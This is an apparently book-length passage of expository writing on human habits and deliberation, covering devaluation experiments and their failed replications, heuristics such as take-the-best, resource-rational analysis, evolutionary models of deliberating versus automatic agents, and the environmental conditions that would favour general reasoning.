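Psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to repeat Adams's result in people by showing that more practice makes them stop responding to devaluation. People do respond to it after short training. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Valentin and colleagues in which volunteers who had eaten their fill of one food were less likely to choose the action that produced it.

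Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) seemed to have shown that longer training turns a planned action into a habit. They taught 31 hungry volunteers to press keys for M&Ms or corn chips when certain patterns appeared on a screen. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three. Each volunteer then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. In the test that followed, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing.

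*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce such an effect. In the first two, people learned to prevent an electric shock or a loud noise, and the experimenters then removed the threat, for example by disconnecting the electrodes from one wrist. In the third, the experimenters told people which outcomes had lost their value. The last two closely followed Tricomi's procedure, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam.

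Those two replications are the hardest to dismiss. In New York, the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses during training, against 1,897 in the one-day group. Yet both groups responded less for the snack they had just eaten too much of, and the difference between their responses to the two snacks was no smaller after longer training. In both replications, the data were nearly four times as likely if training length did not change the effect of devaluation as if it did.

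De Wit and colleagues suggest that three days may be too short. They cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254. Tricomi's volunteers also did the task in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made planning harder. Participants in the replications heard every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more food, whereas Tricomi's heard it only on the first day. The daily reminder could have kept the replications' three-day groups thinking about what they wanted. Equally, Tricomi's one-day group could have done better only because it had heard the instruction more recently.

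Another problem is that the test defines habit by the absence of planning, so a person who keeps pressing may have a strong habit or may be bad at planning. *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* reports that performance on one common version depends more on planning than on the strength of habit. People who remembered which action led to which outcome did better on it, with a correlation of 0.61. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, add that experimenters can mistake a planned action for a habit if the devaluation doesn't fully work, since someone who still wants a few more M&Ms has a good reason to press the key.

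The results also raise doubts about equating habit with model-free control. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that measured model-based and model-free control in a separate task. As expected, people who relied more on model-based control adjusted more to devaluation, but reliance on model-free control was unrelated to how much people adjusted. A human habit may therefore depend less on a stored estimate of reward than on how often someone has made the same response in the same situation.

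### Habits that appear when time is short

Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) found a way to expose habits that people normally override. They taught volunteers to press one of four keys for each of four symbols, as *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* recounts. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols, and both groups learned the new arrangement.

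People who had practised for four days pressed the old key more often than the others when they had very little time to respond, but the two groups did equally well when they had more than 600 milliseconds. Long practice had therefore created a habit, which people suppressed when they had enough time to prepare the right response. That may be why the devaluation experiments did not detect it, since their participants usually had time to think and knew they were being tested.

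People also seem to adjust how much a habit influences them. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, volunteers had at most 600 milliseconds to respond, and a practised sequence of actions sometimes helped them reach their goal and sometimes got in the way. Statistical modelling suggested that at least half of them adjusted how much they relied on the habit depending on whether it helped. The habit's influence also varied with how often they had repeated the sequence.

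People have at least half a second for almost everything they do outside a laboratory, so lack of time alone can't explain why they so often act on habit. The planning-time rule offers a better explanation. A person who has time to reconsider her route to work will usually find that the old one is still best, and she can use that time to think about something else.

### How much of a day is habit

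In *Habits in Everyday Life* (2002), Wendy Wood, Jeffrey Quinn and Deborah Kashy asked people to write down, about once an hour, what they were doing and thinking. They counted an action as habitual if the person did it almost every day and usually in the same place. By this definition, about 43 percent of the actions in one of their two diary studies were habits. People were more likely to be thinking about something unrelated during habitual actions, which makes sense if habits use little of the mental capacity that deliberate tasks compete for.

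People can do something often without doing it by habit. A nurse who checks the same patient's chart every morning may think hard about it each time. To ask about automaticity directly, Amanda Rebar and colleagues, in *How Habitual Is Everyday Life?* (2025), sent 105 people in Britain and Australia six prompts a day for a week, asking what they were doing, whether they had started it by habit, and whether they were carrying it out by habit. People reported starting about 65 percent of their actions by habit and carrying out about 88 percent by habit.

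The gap between the two figures matters when estimating how often people reason. Someone may think carefully about whether to visit her brother and then drive there without thinking about the pedals. A measure of how she drives would count the trip as habit and leave out the decision. Conversely, a man may sit down at his desk at nine out of habit and then work on a problem he has never seen before.

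These figures depend on people's reports about their own minds, which can be informative. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room. This is close to a devaluation test outside the laboratory, and the reports predicted its result. But in de Wit's Amsterdam experiment, people who had trained for three days were more likely than the one-day group to say they pressed without having to consciously remember to, yet they responded to devaluation just as much. A report that an action felt automatic therefore doesn't show that the person would continue it after it stopped being useful. The person may also have made a quick decision and forgotten it by the time the prompt arrived.

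Surveys that prompt people at random times also give most weight to whatever takes longest. Suppose a woman is awake for 16 hours a day and spends ten minutes deliberating. Six prompts a day for a week would miss her deliberation completely in about two weeks out of three. In those weeks, the survey would record only activities like washing up and commuting, even if she had spent the ten minutes each day deciding whether to leave her husband.

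An action can be both habitual and intended. Of the actions that Rebar and colleagues recorded, about three quarters matched what people intended, and nearly half were both intended and started by habit. Most theories treat planning and habit as competitors for control, but *Hierarchical Action Control* discusses how they can also work together. A person can choose a goal by deliberation and carry out the steps by habit. For example, a forager who decides to cook for a visitor doesn't have to decide how to hold the knife.

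### Habits as acquired modules

In another commentary on Burkart and colleagues, Samuel Nordli and Peter Todd propose that people acquire secondary modules, such as a chess player's practised grasp of a position, by forming habits. Inborn modules exploit conditions that stay the same for many generations, while habits exploit those that change too quickly for natural selection but last for much of a lifetime, such as the land around an animal's den or the controls of a car. Nordli and Todd suggest that such temporary stability is so common that selection favoured a general ability to find it and build routines around it.

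There is evidence that instincts and habits share circuits in the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that includes the striatum. These circuits encode both the fixed sequence of movements every rat uses to groom itself and the path a particular rat has learned through a maze. When a rat repeats a rewarded sequence often enough, the circuits store it as a single unit that a cue can trigger. This would help explain why an observer can't tell an instinct from a well-practised skill by its speed.

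Nordli and Todd think that general intelligence first evolved with the control of movement, as a way to search for useful new actions that an animal could then make automatic. They think it later extended to other kinds of problem. The basal ganglia are a weak basis for this part of the proposal. All vertebrates have them, and they probably evolved more than 560 million years ago, so their presence can't explain why humans reason so much more than other animals. Rats also form habits by trial and error, without needing the kind of reasoning that lets a person solve an unfamiliar problem.

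General intelligence can itself lead people to act mostly on habit. If people use reasoning to find a routine and practice then makes it automatic, they have less reason to think about the same problem again. Suppose a forager spends half an hour working out a new path to the river that saves her five minutes a day. She recovers the time in six days, and over ten years the path saves her about 300 hours. Almost all her walks to the river in those years would be habitual, even though she found the path by reasoning.

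## When a simple rule does better than deliberation

Even if thinking took no time, a forager can sometimes get a better answer from a heuristic that ignores most of what she knows than from careful use of all of it. The planning-time rule doesn't cover this case, since it only gives her a reason to stop thinking when further thought isn't worth the time. How well deliberation works for her can also depend on how many other people deliberate.

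### Why ignoring information can help

Suppose a forager wants to predict how many tubers her next trip will bring. Shady patches yield 12 on average and sunny ones 8, and yields vary from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 6. These numbers are invented, and the forager doesn't know them. She could average her past trips to shady and sunny patches separately, or she could ignore shade and average all her trips.

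To compare the two methods, let f be the true average for the kind of patch she is about to visit and g her prediction. Her prediction depends on which past trips she happened to make, so let ḡ be its average over all the sets of trips she could have made. If chance adds e to the next yield, her error is

f + e − g = e + (f − ḡ) + (ḡ − g).

When we square this and take the average, the cross-products disappear, because e and ḡ − g are both zero on average and independent of each other. This leaves

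average squared error = (f − ḡ)² + average of (ḡ − g)² + average of e² = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far off her predictions are on average. Variance is how much they depend on the trips she happened to make. Noise is the variation that no method can predict, which here is 6², or 36.

If she makes n trips to each kind of patch and averages each kind separately, her bias is zero and her variance is 36/n. If she ignores shade, she predicts about 10 for every patch, so her bias is 2. But she now averages twice as many trips for each prediction, which halves the variance to 18/n.

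| Past trips to each kind of patch | Error if she uses shade | Error if she ignores shade |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 + 18 + 36 = 54 | 4 + 9 + 36 = 49 |
| 4 | 0 + 9 + 36 = 45 | 4 + 4.5 + 36 = 44.5 |
| 9 | 0 + 4 + 36 = 40 | 4 + 2 + 36 = 42 |
| 36 | 0 + 1 + 36 = 37 | 4 + 0.5 + 36 = 40.5 |

With four trips or fewer to each, she predicts better by ignoring shade, even though shade really does affect the yield.

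Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 days. More complex curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the temperatures on the other days. The most complex curves had fitted random variation in the samples as well as the seasonal pattern.

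### One good reason

The forager who ignores shade can predict her yield, but she has no basis for choosing between a shady patch and a sunny one. Take-the-best is a heuristic for choices like this. It uses cues, each of which either favours an option or doesn't, and ranks them by validity:

validity = correct inferences from the cue / all inferences it allows.

To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, a person might ask whether each has a football team in the top league. Suppose that in 50 pairs of cities exactly one city has a team, and that city is the larger in 45 of them. The cue's validity is then 0.9. The person checks cues from most to least valid until one favours one city. She then chooses that city and ignores the remaining cues, even if they all point to the other.

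Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) compared two simple rules, take-the-best and tallying, with multiple regression on 20 sets of real data. Tallying counts the cues on each side without weighting them, while multiple regression is the standard statistical method for weighting and adding cues. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Regression fitted the first half best, but on average both simple rules predicted the second half better. Take-the-best predicted it most accurately, although it used an average of only 2.4 cues per decision, against 7.7 for the other two methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

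Take-the-best seems to succeed because it ignores how cues depend on one another. A more thorough version would recalculate each later cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. But if the first cue settles 40 of 50 pairs, only ten remain for judging the second, so the ranking varies a lot from sample to sample. When Gigerenzer and Brighton ranked the cues this way in the city task, accuracy fell to about the level of more complex methods.

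### When simple rules lose

More observations reduce variance but not bias, so with enough data a flexible method should do better than any rule that ignores something relevant. The forager's flexible method does so after her fifth trip to each kind of patch.

Nick Chater and colleagues (2003) seemed to find such a reversal in the city task when they compared take-the-best with a neural network and three other complex methods. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when the methods learned from up to 40 percent of the cities, but the others did better with more. However, Chater's team tested each method on all the cities, including those it had learned from, which rewards memorising. When Brighton (2006) tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size, so the task no longer provides evidence of a reversal. But the list of cities is small, so the result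 is weak evidence about what works for someone with thousands of observations.

A simple rule can also do worse because it doesn't suit the cues. Suppose five independent cues each point to the better patch 70 percent of the time. A forager who goes with the majority is right 84 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one who follows a single cue. If all five cues reflect the same fact and always agree, going with the majority is no more accurate than following one.

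It can be hard to tell in advance which rule will suit an environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which the cues were uncorrelated and each cue mattered more than all the later cues combined. Take-the-best has no bias in that environment, but the more thorough version of it predicted better because it had less variance. In another artificial environment, where every cue was as closely correlated with the answer as possible, take-the-best predicted better.

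Gigerenzer and Brighton think the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics suited to different environments. A person has to choose the right heuristic to benefit, and she may have too little experience to do so. Suppose one rule is right 70 percent of the time and another 65 percent. If she tries them on separate decisions, she needs about 700 decisions with each before the expected difference in their success rates is twice its standard error. To tell 84 percent from 70, she needs only about 70 with each. She can therefore learn to avoid a badly unsuitable rule, but for finer choices she would have to rely on evolution, other people or experience with similar problems. *Deciding How To Decide*, by Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, reviews many recent models of how people choose a way of deciding, but the choice in these models is typically between careful computation and an automatic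 default, which is simpler than choosing among many heuristics.

Someone can work through take-the-best's cues slowly and consciously, and her visual system can combine many cues without any deliberation, so the rule's success also doesn't show that people do better without deliberating. Studies of skilled movement are more relevant. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite experiments in which expert golfers, but not novices, putted better when they had only three seconds than when they had unlimited time. Experienced handball players also made better decisions with less time. These experts had already practised the right response for years, so the experiments support relying on habit in a familiar task more than they support relying on a simple rule in a new one.

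### Thinking as much as it is worth

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) that, of the mental procedures a human brain can carry out, people use the one that best balances good results against the time and mental effort it takes. On this account, simple rules are often the best use of limited time and mental capacity. The planning-time rule is a special case that counts only time.

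Suppose someone guesses the weight of a pig and starts 16 kilograms off. She loses 1 point for each kilogram of error in her final guess and 3 points for each step of further thought. Each step halves her error, so the first saves her 8 points, the second 4 and the third only 2. She should therefore stop after two steps, while she is still 4 kilograms off. An observer who compared her only with a perfect judge would call the remaining error a bias.

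If thinking took no time or effort, the forager should, on Lieder and Griffiths's account, go on until the error disappeared. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that more computation can make a prediction worse even then. The example of the shady patches suggests a way to partly reconcile the two accounts. With two past trips to each kind of patch, she does better to ignore shade than to take her averages at face value. But she would do better still by adjusting for shade by about 31 percent of the difference she has seen, which lowers her error from 49 to 47.8. Information therefore does no harm to someone who gives it the right weight, but that weight depends on how much shade really matters, and she would need many more trips to find that out.

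A common objection to resource-rational analysis is that a researcher can choose the penalty per step after seeing the behaviour. A penalty between 2 and 4 makes it best to stop 4 kilograms off, as the woman does, and one between 4 and 8 would make it best to stop 8 kilograms off. If the penalty can be chosen to fit any stopping point, the analysis doesn't explain why she stopped where she did.

Researchers can test the account by estimating the cost in one situation and keeping it fixed in another. With a cost of 3 per step, doubling the penalty for error should make her take a third step and end up 2 kilograms off. If she stopped at the same point as before, that would be evidence against the explanation. The objection is therefore a good objection to explanations that fit the costs to a single result, but it doesn't rule out the approach.

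### When planners make life easier for everyone

The benefit the forager gets from planning can also depend on how many of her neighbours plan.

*Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making* (Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues, 2015) models a population of planners and automatic agents who forage for food. An automatic agent immediately eats whatever it finds. A planner spreads the food evenly over the time until it expects to find more. Eating a share z of an item adds z/(a + z) to fitness, so each extra bite is worth less than the one before. If a is 0.15, eating an item all at once adds 0.87, but eating a fifth of it on each of five days adds 2.86 in total. Planning therefore raises fitness a lot when food is scarce, but by only about 9 percent when agents find food on nine days out of ten.

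Automatic agents are faster, so they reach more of the food first. Which type survives depends on how large this advantage is and how much food there is.

| | Small advantage in speed | Large advantage in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce food | Planners take over | Whichever type is common enough at the start takes over |
| Plentiful food | Both types survive | Automatic agents take over |

Toupo and colleagues then let planners change these conditions. Planners might invent things that make food more plentiful, or they might let people live closer together, which increases competition and favours speed. Either change helps the automatic agents. The two types can settle into a stable mixture if the change happens quickly, but their numbers can rise and fall endlessly if it is slow enough. *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* describes an earlier, more complicated simulation in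 which deliberation sometimes died out completely.

Rand, Tomlin and colleagues (2017), in *Cyclical population dynamics of automatic versus controlled processing*, use a more general model that doesn't depend on how agents eat. If a share x of the population deliberates,

fitness of a deliberator = 1 − c − w(1 − x)

fitness of an automatic agent = 1 − p.

Here c is the fixed amount an agent loses by deliberating, w is the extra harm that automatic agents do to deliberators (for example, by taking food the deliberators had counted on), and p is how much an automatic agent loses by being inflexible. Deliberators gradually make the world safer and more stable, so p moves towards 1 − x after a delay.

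If c + w is more than 1, deliberators can't establish themselves even in the harshest world, so only automatic agents survive. If it is less than 1, both types survive. Deliberators can never completely replace automatic agents, because in the comfortable world they would create, an automatic agent would do just as well without incurring c.

In an example from Rand and colleagues, with c = 0.5 and w = 0.15, the two types are in balance when 41 percent of agents deliberate. The population stays there only if p responds quickly. If the delay is longer than about 28 of the model's time units, deliberators keep spreading past the balance point because conditions are still harsh enough to give them an advantage. By the time conditions become comfortable, there are too many deliberators for balance, and automatic agents multiply. Conditions then slowly worsen until deliberation is worthwhile again.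 Rand and colleagues found similar cycles in several more complex versions of the model, including one in which each agent could use both kinds of processing.

As in Rogers's paradox, selection settles on a mixture with lower average fitness than the population could have. Average fitness is 0.41 at the balance point, but would reach its maximum of 0.54 if 79 percent of agents deliberated. Each deliberator helps make the world safer for everyone, but no one else shares the burden of deliberating.

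Rand and colleagues suggest that such cycles might help explain why some technologically advanced societies collapsed, though they call the historical evidence only suggestive. The model also assumes that inventions reduce the need for flexible thinking. If inventions often created unfamiliar problems instead, p could rise as deliberation spread, and nothing in the model would then limit deliberation.

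### Deliberating only when it is cheap

The same person deliberates on some occasions and not on others. *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (Bear and Rand, 2016) models agents who can do either each time they interact. Two agents meet, and each can cooperate by giving up c to provide the other with a larger benefit b. With probability q they have a continuing relationship, in which an agent does better by cooperating if the other also cooperates. Otherwise they will never meet again, and an agent always does better by refusing to cooperate (defecting).

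An agent can't tell these situations apart by intuition, so its intuitive response is the same in both. It can find out which one it is in by deliberating, which takes an amount of effort that varies randomly each time. The agent deliberates only if the effort required is below a threshold, and the threshold evolves along with the intuitive response.

For an agent that intuitively cooperates, deliberation is useful only when it reveals a one-off encounter, where defecting saves c. The average benefit of deliberating is therefore (1 − q)c, and the agent does best to deliberate only when the cost is below this threshold. Suppose c is 1, q is 0.8 and the cost of deliberating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The threshold is then 0.2, so the agent deliberates in 20 percent of its encounters, and deliberation changes what it does in 4 percent of all encounters. If q rises to 0.9,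 the 4 percent falls to 1 percent. An ability to deliberate can therefore survive even if it rarely changes what an agent does.

Only two strategies survive in this model. When continuing relationships are rare, agents always defect and never deliberate, because if partners never cooperate, an agent gains nothing by finding out that a relationship will continue. When continuing relationships are common enough, agents cooperate by intuition and deliberate when it takes little effort, so they can defect in one-off encounters. If an agent loses nothing by offering to cooperate with a defector in a continuing relationship, this second strategy can persist when q, the share of encounters that are in continuing relationships, is greater than c/b, the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit. With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, continuing relationships would have to make up more than a quarter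 of encounters.

*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) reports that selection never favours agents who deliberate in order to override an impulse to defect. That result depends on how the cost of deliberation varies. Suppose instead that deliberation is free half the time and costs 1 otherwise, with b = 4, c = 1 and q = 0.3. If everyone defects by intuition but cooperates in a continuing relationship whenever deliberation is free, a partner in such a relationship cooperates half the time. Deliberating then gains an agent 0.3 × 3 × 0.5, or 0.45, so it is worthwhile when it is free but not when it costs 1. Cooperating by intuition would gain the same 0.45 but lose 0.7 in one-off encounters. Agents who are selfish by intuition and cooperative on reflection could therefore persist.

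### Does hurrying make people generous?

If people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they deliberate, they should be more generous when they have to decide quickly. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak (2012) tested this with groups of four strangers. Each person received $4 and could put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Contributors therefore got back only 50 cents from each dollar they put in. Some people had to decide within ten seconds and others had to wait at least ten. Among those who kept to the time limits, the hurried group contributed about 15 percentage points more of their money.

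Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Across all participants, the hurried group gave 0.37 percentage points less, which is practically no difference. It gave 10.37 points more when the analysis included only people who kept to the time limits.

Leaving people out could explain the entire second result. About two thirds of the hurried group took longer than ten seconds, but only 7.5 percent of the other group failed to wait. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 70 percent, while the rest decide slowly and give 50 percent, whatever the instructions. Leaving the slow people out of the hurried group raises its average to 70 percent. The other group loses almost nobody and still averages 60 percent. Hurrying would then seem to raise giving by 10 points, even though it changed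 nobody's decision.

Rand replied in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, where, according to Medical Xpress (2017), he accepted that the results were consistent with both selection bias and a real effect, and offered further analyses in favour of a real one. Counting everyone can hide an effect if many people ignore the instruction, but the instruction did make people faster. In all but one laboratory, the hurried group averaged 11 to 16 seconds and the other group 22 to 34. Bouwmeester and colleagues add that if hurrying made the fast deciders more generous, it must also have made the slow ones less generous, since there was no overall difference, and nobody has shown that it did.

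Studies that limited deliberation in other ways don't clearly support the effect. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure made people more selfish, and *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* found that people cooperated less when they had a second mental task to do.

The replication counts against the claim that hurrying people makes them more generous in this kind of game, and it removes some of the evidence that Bear and Rand's model describes human cooperation. The amounts people gave after waiting are also hard to reconcile with the model. The group that had to wait contributed about 50 to 80 percent of their money on average, depending on the laboratory, although keeping it all would have earned them more. Some had misunderstood the game, but contributions were similar among those who understood it. Many people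 evidently care about fairness or about the others in the group, while the model's agents care only about their own payoff.

The experiment didn't test whether people deliberate more when deliberating takes less effort or when one-off encounters are more common. To test the threshold, researchers would have to vary the effort required or the share of one-off encounters, and measure how often people choose to find out which situation they are in. The replication is also not evidence for or against take-the-best, which concerns the accuracy of predictions rather than generosity.

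## Which environments would repay a general reasoner

In Bear and Rand's model of cooperation, agents keep the ability to deliberate even though it rarely changes what they do. In the model, this ability has a drawback only when agents use it, whereas a large brain uses energy and delays adulthood even when its owner isn't reasoning. The benefits of a large brain can outweigh these drawbacks only in an environment with problems that reasoning can solve. How often such problems must arise depends on how much is at stake and how many people face the problem at once.

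### How rarely people can need an ability

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ability to reason lowers the number of children people raise by 5 percent in every generation. It helps only in severe droughts, which strike a whole generation at once, when it raises survival from 45 to 60 percent. The ratio of reasoners to other people changes by a factor of 0.95 in an ordinary generation and by 0.95 × 0.60/0.45, or about 1.27, in a drought.

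Over 20 generations with four droughts, the ratio changes by a factor of 0.95²⁰ × (0.60/0.45)⁴, or 1.13, so reasoners become more common. With only two droughts the factor is 0.64, and they become rarer. Logarithms turn these products into sums, which makes the break-even point easy to find. If droughts strike a fraction f of generations, the logarithm of the ratio changes on average by

f ln(0.60/0.45) + ln(0.95)

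per generation. This is positive when f is greater than about 0.18, or slightly more than one generation in six. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is one drought every 140 years. About four people in five would then live and die without meeting the danger that makes their ability worth having.

A line's growth over several generations is the product of its growth in each one. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, compares an animal that has two offspring, each of which has two more, with one that has three offspring, each of which has one. Both lines average two offspring per generation, but the first animal has four grandchildren and the second has three. The average that gives the right total is the geometric mean, which is √(3 × 1), or 1.73, for the second line. It is roughly μ − σ²/2μ, where μ is the ordinary average and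 σ² the variance, so if two lines have the same ordinary average, the one whose success varies more grows more slowly in the long run. *The fitness value of information* expresses the same rule using logarithms. The type with the highest average logarithm of growth grows fastest in the long run, even if another type has higher average growth.

Frank warns that as a general principle the geometric mean "misleads as often as it helps", partly because types compete and the success of one depends on how common the other is. In the drought example, competition does not change the ratio of reasoners to others as long as it reduces both in the same proportion. Luck still matters, because if each generation has a one in five chance of drought, ten generations in a row will have none about 11 percent of the time, and this lowers the ratio by 40 percent. If only a few families have the ability to reason,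 it may disappear before the next drought.

### When only some people are in danger

Now suppose the same danger strikes one person in five in every generation, instead of everyone in one generation out of five. For example, some people might get lost each year in unfamiliar country. Of 100 people who can't reason, the 80 who stay safe survive, along with 9 of the 20 in danger, which makes 89. Of 100 reasoners, 92 survive (80 + 12), but they have 5 percent fewer children, which is equivalent to 87.4 survivors. Selection therefore no longer favors reasoning. It would do so only if the danger struck at least 29 percent of people.

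After a drought that strikes everyone, all the survivors have been through it, so reasoners are a third more common among them than they were in the population before it. When a danger strikes people separately, most survivors never faced it, so the reasoners' advantage is smaller. In that case, the ordinary average across people is the right measure, because good and bad luck even out within each generation. The crises in the illustration that answered Wallace struck people separately.

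Many real dangers lie in between. A drought, for example, may spare a valley with a deep spring. For two types whose success varies independently, *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness* (2022) gives a measure that covers the whole range, m − ρσ²/2m. Here m is a type's average success, σ² is the variance of that success, and ρ is the correlation in success between individuals of the same type. If success is 3 half the time and 1 the other half, the measure falls from 2 when individuals' success is uncorrelated (ρ = 0) to 1.75 when they all have the same success (ρ = 1).

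### What makes an environment complex

In *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gave the best-known account of which environments favour minds. *The animal sensorimotor organization* quotes his thesis: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity." By complexity he meant heterogeneity. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* explains that, on his account, cognition helps an animal by using information about which conditions it is in.

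Variety in an environment makes general reasoning useful only when different situations call for different actions. A rainforest has thousands of plant species, but a caterpillar that eats only one of them can treat all the rest alike. The number of situations that call for different actions depends on the animal as well as the place. An animal with hands can do more with a fallen branch than one with hooves. *The animal sensorimotor organization* likewise argues that the environment can't fully explain how animal cognition began, and gives more weight to how the animal is organised.

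How well a general reasoner does also depends on how fast the best action changes, how reliable the cues are, how much is at stake and how much the situations have in common. Changing the survival rates in the drought example shows the effect of stakes and cues.

| Drought | Survival without reasoning | Survival with reasoning | Share of generations with drought needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
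| As above | 45% | 60% | 18% |
| Deadlier | 20% | 35% | 9% |
| Milder | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Unclear signs of where to find water | 45% | 52.5% | 33% |
| No signs | 45% | 45% | Never |

Reasoning saves 15 people in every 100 in each of the first three rows, but it is worth most in the deadliest drought, where those 15 are the largest share of the survivors. If the signs are so unclear that reasoning saves half as many people, droughts have to be nearly twice as common for reasoning to be worthwhile.

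High stakes don't always favour thinking, though. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, modelled a jellyfish that either swims briskly all the time, as if it were always fleeing, or uses a sensor to decide when to flee. They define complexity as

γ = (v_c − v_f)(1 − p) / [(v_h − v_m)p],

where p is the chance that a predator is present. The numerator is what the animal gains by staying put instead of fleeing when it is safe, and the denominator is what it gains by fleeing instead of staying when it isn't. If γ is close to 1, both mistakes matter about equally, and it is useful to know which situation one is in. If γ is close to 0, missing a predator is so much worse than fleeing for nothing that the jellyfish does well to flee all the time, without sensing anything.

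A poor sensor can still be useful in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jellyfish stands to lose 10 units to predators over its lifetime and 4 to needless fleeing, so γ is 0.4. With a weak sensor that is right 69 percent of the time, whether or not a predator is present, it saves 2.8 units by staying put but loses 3.1 to predators, so it does worse than a jellyfish that always flees. If the same sensor triggers more easily, the jellyfish flees half the time when there is no predator but misses only 16 percent of predators, so it saves 2.0 units and loses 1.6. The sensor is now worth having if it uses less than 0.4 units. A forager can use weak reasoning in a similar way, guarding against the worse mistake by eating only a tiny piece of an unfamiliar root.

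Turner and colleagues also found that the same environmental change can have opposite effects on different populations. When predators become deadlier (a lower γ), a population with poor sensors may lose them and go back to always fleeing, while one with good sensors evolves better ones, because each mistake now does more harm. The model includes neither learning nor reasoning. But if reasoning responds the same way, a species that reasons a little might lose the ability under conditions in which a species that reasons well would evolve to reason better.

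### Why unpredictability is not enough

If water remains in one valley out of ten during a drought, and nothing shows which, a reasoner can only guess like everyone else, and her brain needs more energy than theirs. More body fat would help her more, because it keeps her alive longer whichever valley she tries. Fat reduces the difference in reproductive success between good and bad years, which raises the geometric mean even if it doesn't raise the ordinary average. Having many children, so that some survive, can also help a lineage recover without any prediction.

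Stephens found the same limit for learning, which helps only if events are regular enough for experience to be a guide. Niemelä, Vainikka and colleagues (2012), in *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence...*, therefore expect flexible behaviour in moderately variable environments and fixed behaviour in environments that are constant or too variable for the animal to keep up with. They had not tested this. In one of their examples, Norway rats live in variable places and keep picking up new foods from one another, while black rats live in more stable places and change little after learning as juveniles. This difference between the species could have other causes.

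An event can be unpredictable and still leave clues about what to do once it has happened. Nobody in the forager's family could have known that their river would dry up, but she could work out where to dig from the soil that the pigs had turned over. A general reasoner does best where neither evolution nor experience could have supplied the answer in advance, but there is evidence from which to work it out.

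### Preparing for problems that have never occurred

Some evolutionary psychologists think selection cannot, even in principle, prepare a mind for new problems. Selection builds a complex ability over many generations by favouring whoever best handles some recurring condition, and a new problem has by definition not recurred. Egeland (2022), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*, quotes Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, who argue that if "novel" means something that "bears no resemblance to anything in the past", nothing could have evolved to deal with it.

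Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, accepts this argument but denies that the problems people solve are new in that sense. Their details may be new, but they share abstract relations that have held throughout evolution. For example, things that look alike tend to behave alike, some events reliably occur together, and causes produce their effects. The forager had never seen that creeper, but she relied on the fact that animals dig where there is food, an instance of the much older regularity that animals act for results. Koenigshofer concludes that general intelligence is a collection of adaptations to such relations rather than to novelty.

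The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa takes the opposite view. As Koenigshofer and Egeland describe his hypothesis, general intelligence evolved as a specialised adaptation to problems that were new in evolutionary terms, and became important when people left the African savanna. Kanazawa thinks such an adaptation could have evolved if new problems came up often enough, with "a different problem each time". Koenigshofer objects that a problem can't be frequent if it doesn't recur.

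An ability to solve new problems can evolve if the same kind of problem recurs. A stranger's face is new to the person who sees it, for example, but people have seen faces in every generation. Suppose there are 60 kinds of crisis, such as a blight, a flood or a new disease, each of which strikes one generation in 300 and has its own solution, which raises survival from 45 to 60 percent. An instinct for dealing with one of them would add ln(0.60/0.45)/300, or 0.096 percent, to growth per generation, so selection would reject it if it reduced growth by even 0.1 percent in other ways. But some crisis strikes about one generation in five, so a general reasoner that could solve all of them would add about 5.8 percent, which is more than the 5 percent by which reasoning reduces growth. Selection would therefore favor general reasoning even though each kind of crisis is too rare to produce an instinct.

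Koenigshofer is right, however, that selection can favor general reasoning in this way only if the problems have something in common. If the same reasoning could solve only 30 of the 60 crises, it would be useful in one generation out of ten, and selection would remove it. He also quotes Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues, who point out that most rare events affect too few individuals to exert consistent selection. This objection is fair for emergencies that strike individuals separately, which must be more common for selection to favor the ability, but it is weaker for a drought or an epidemic that strikes a whole population.

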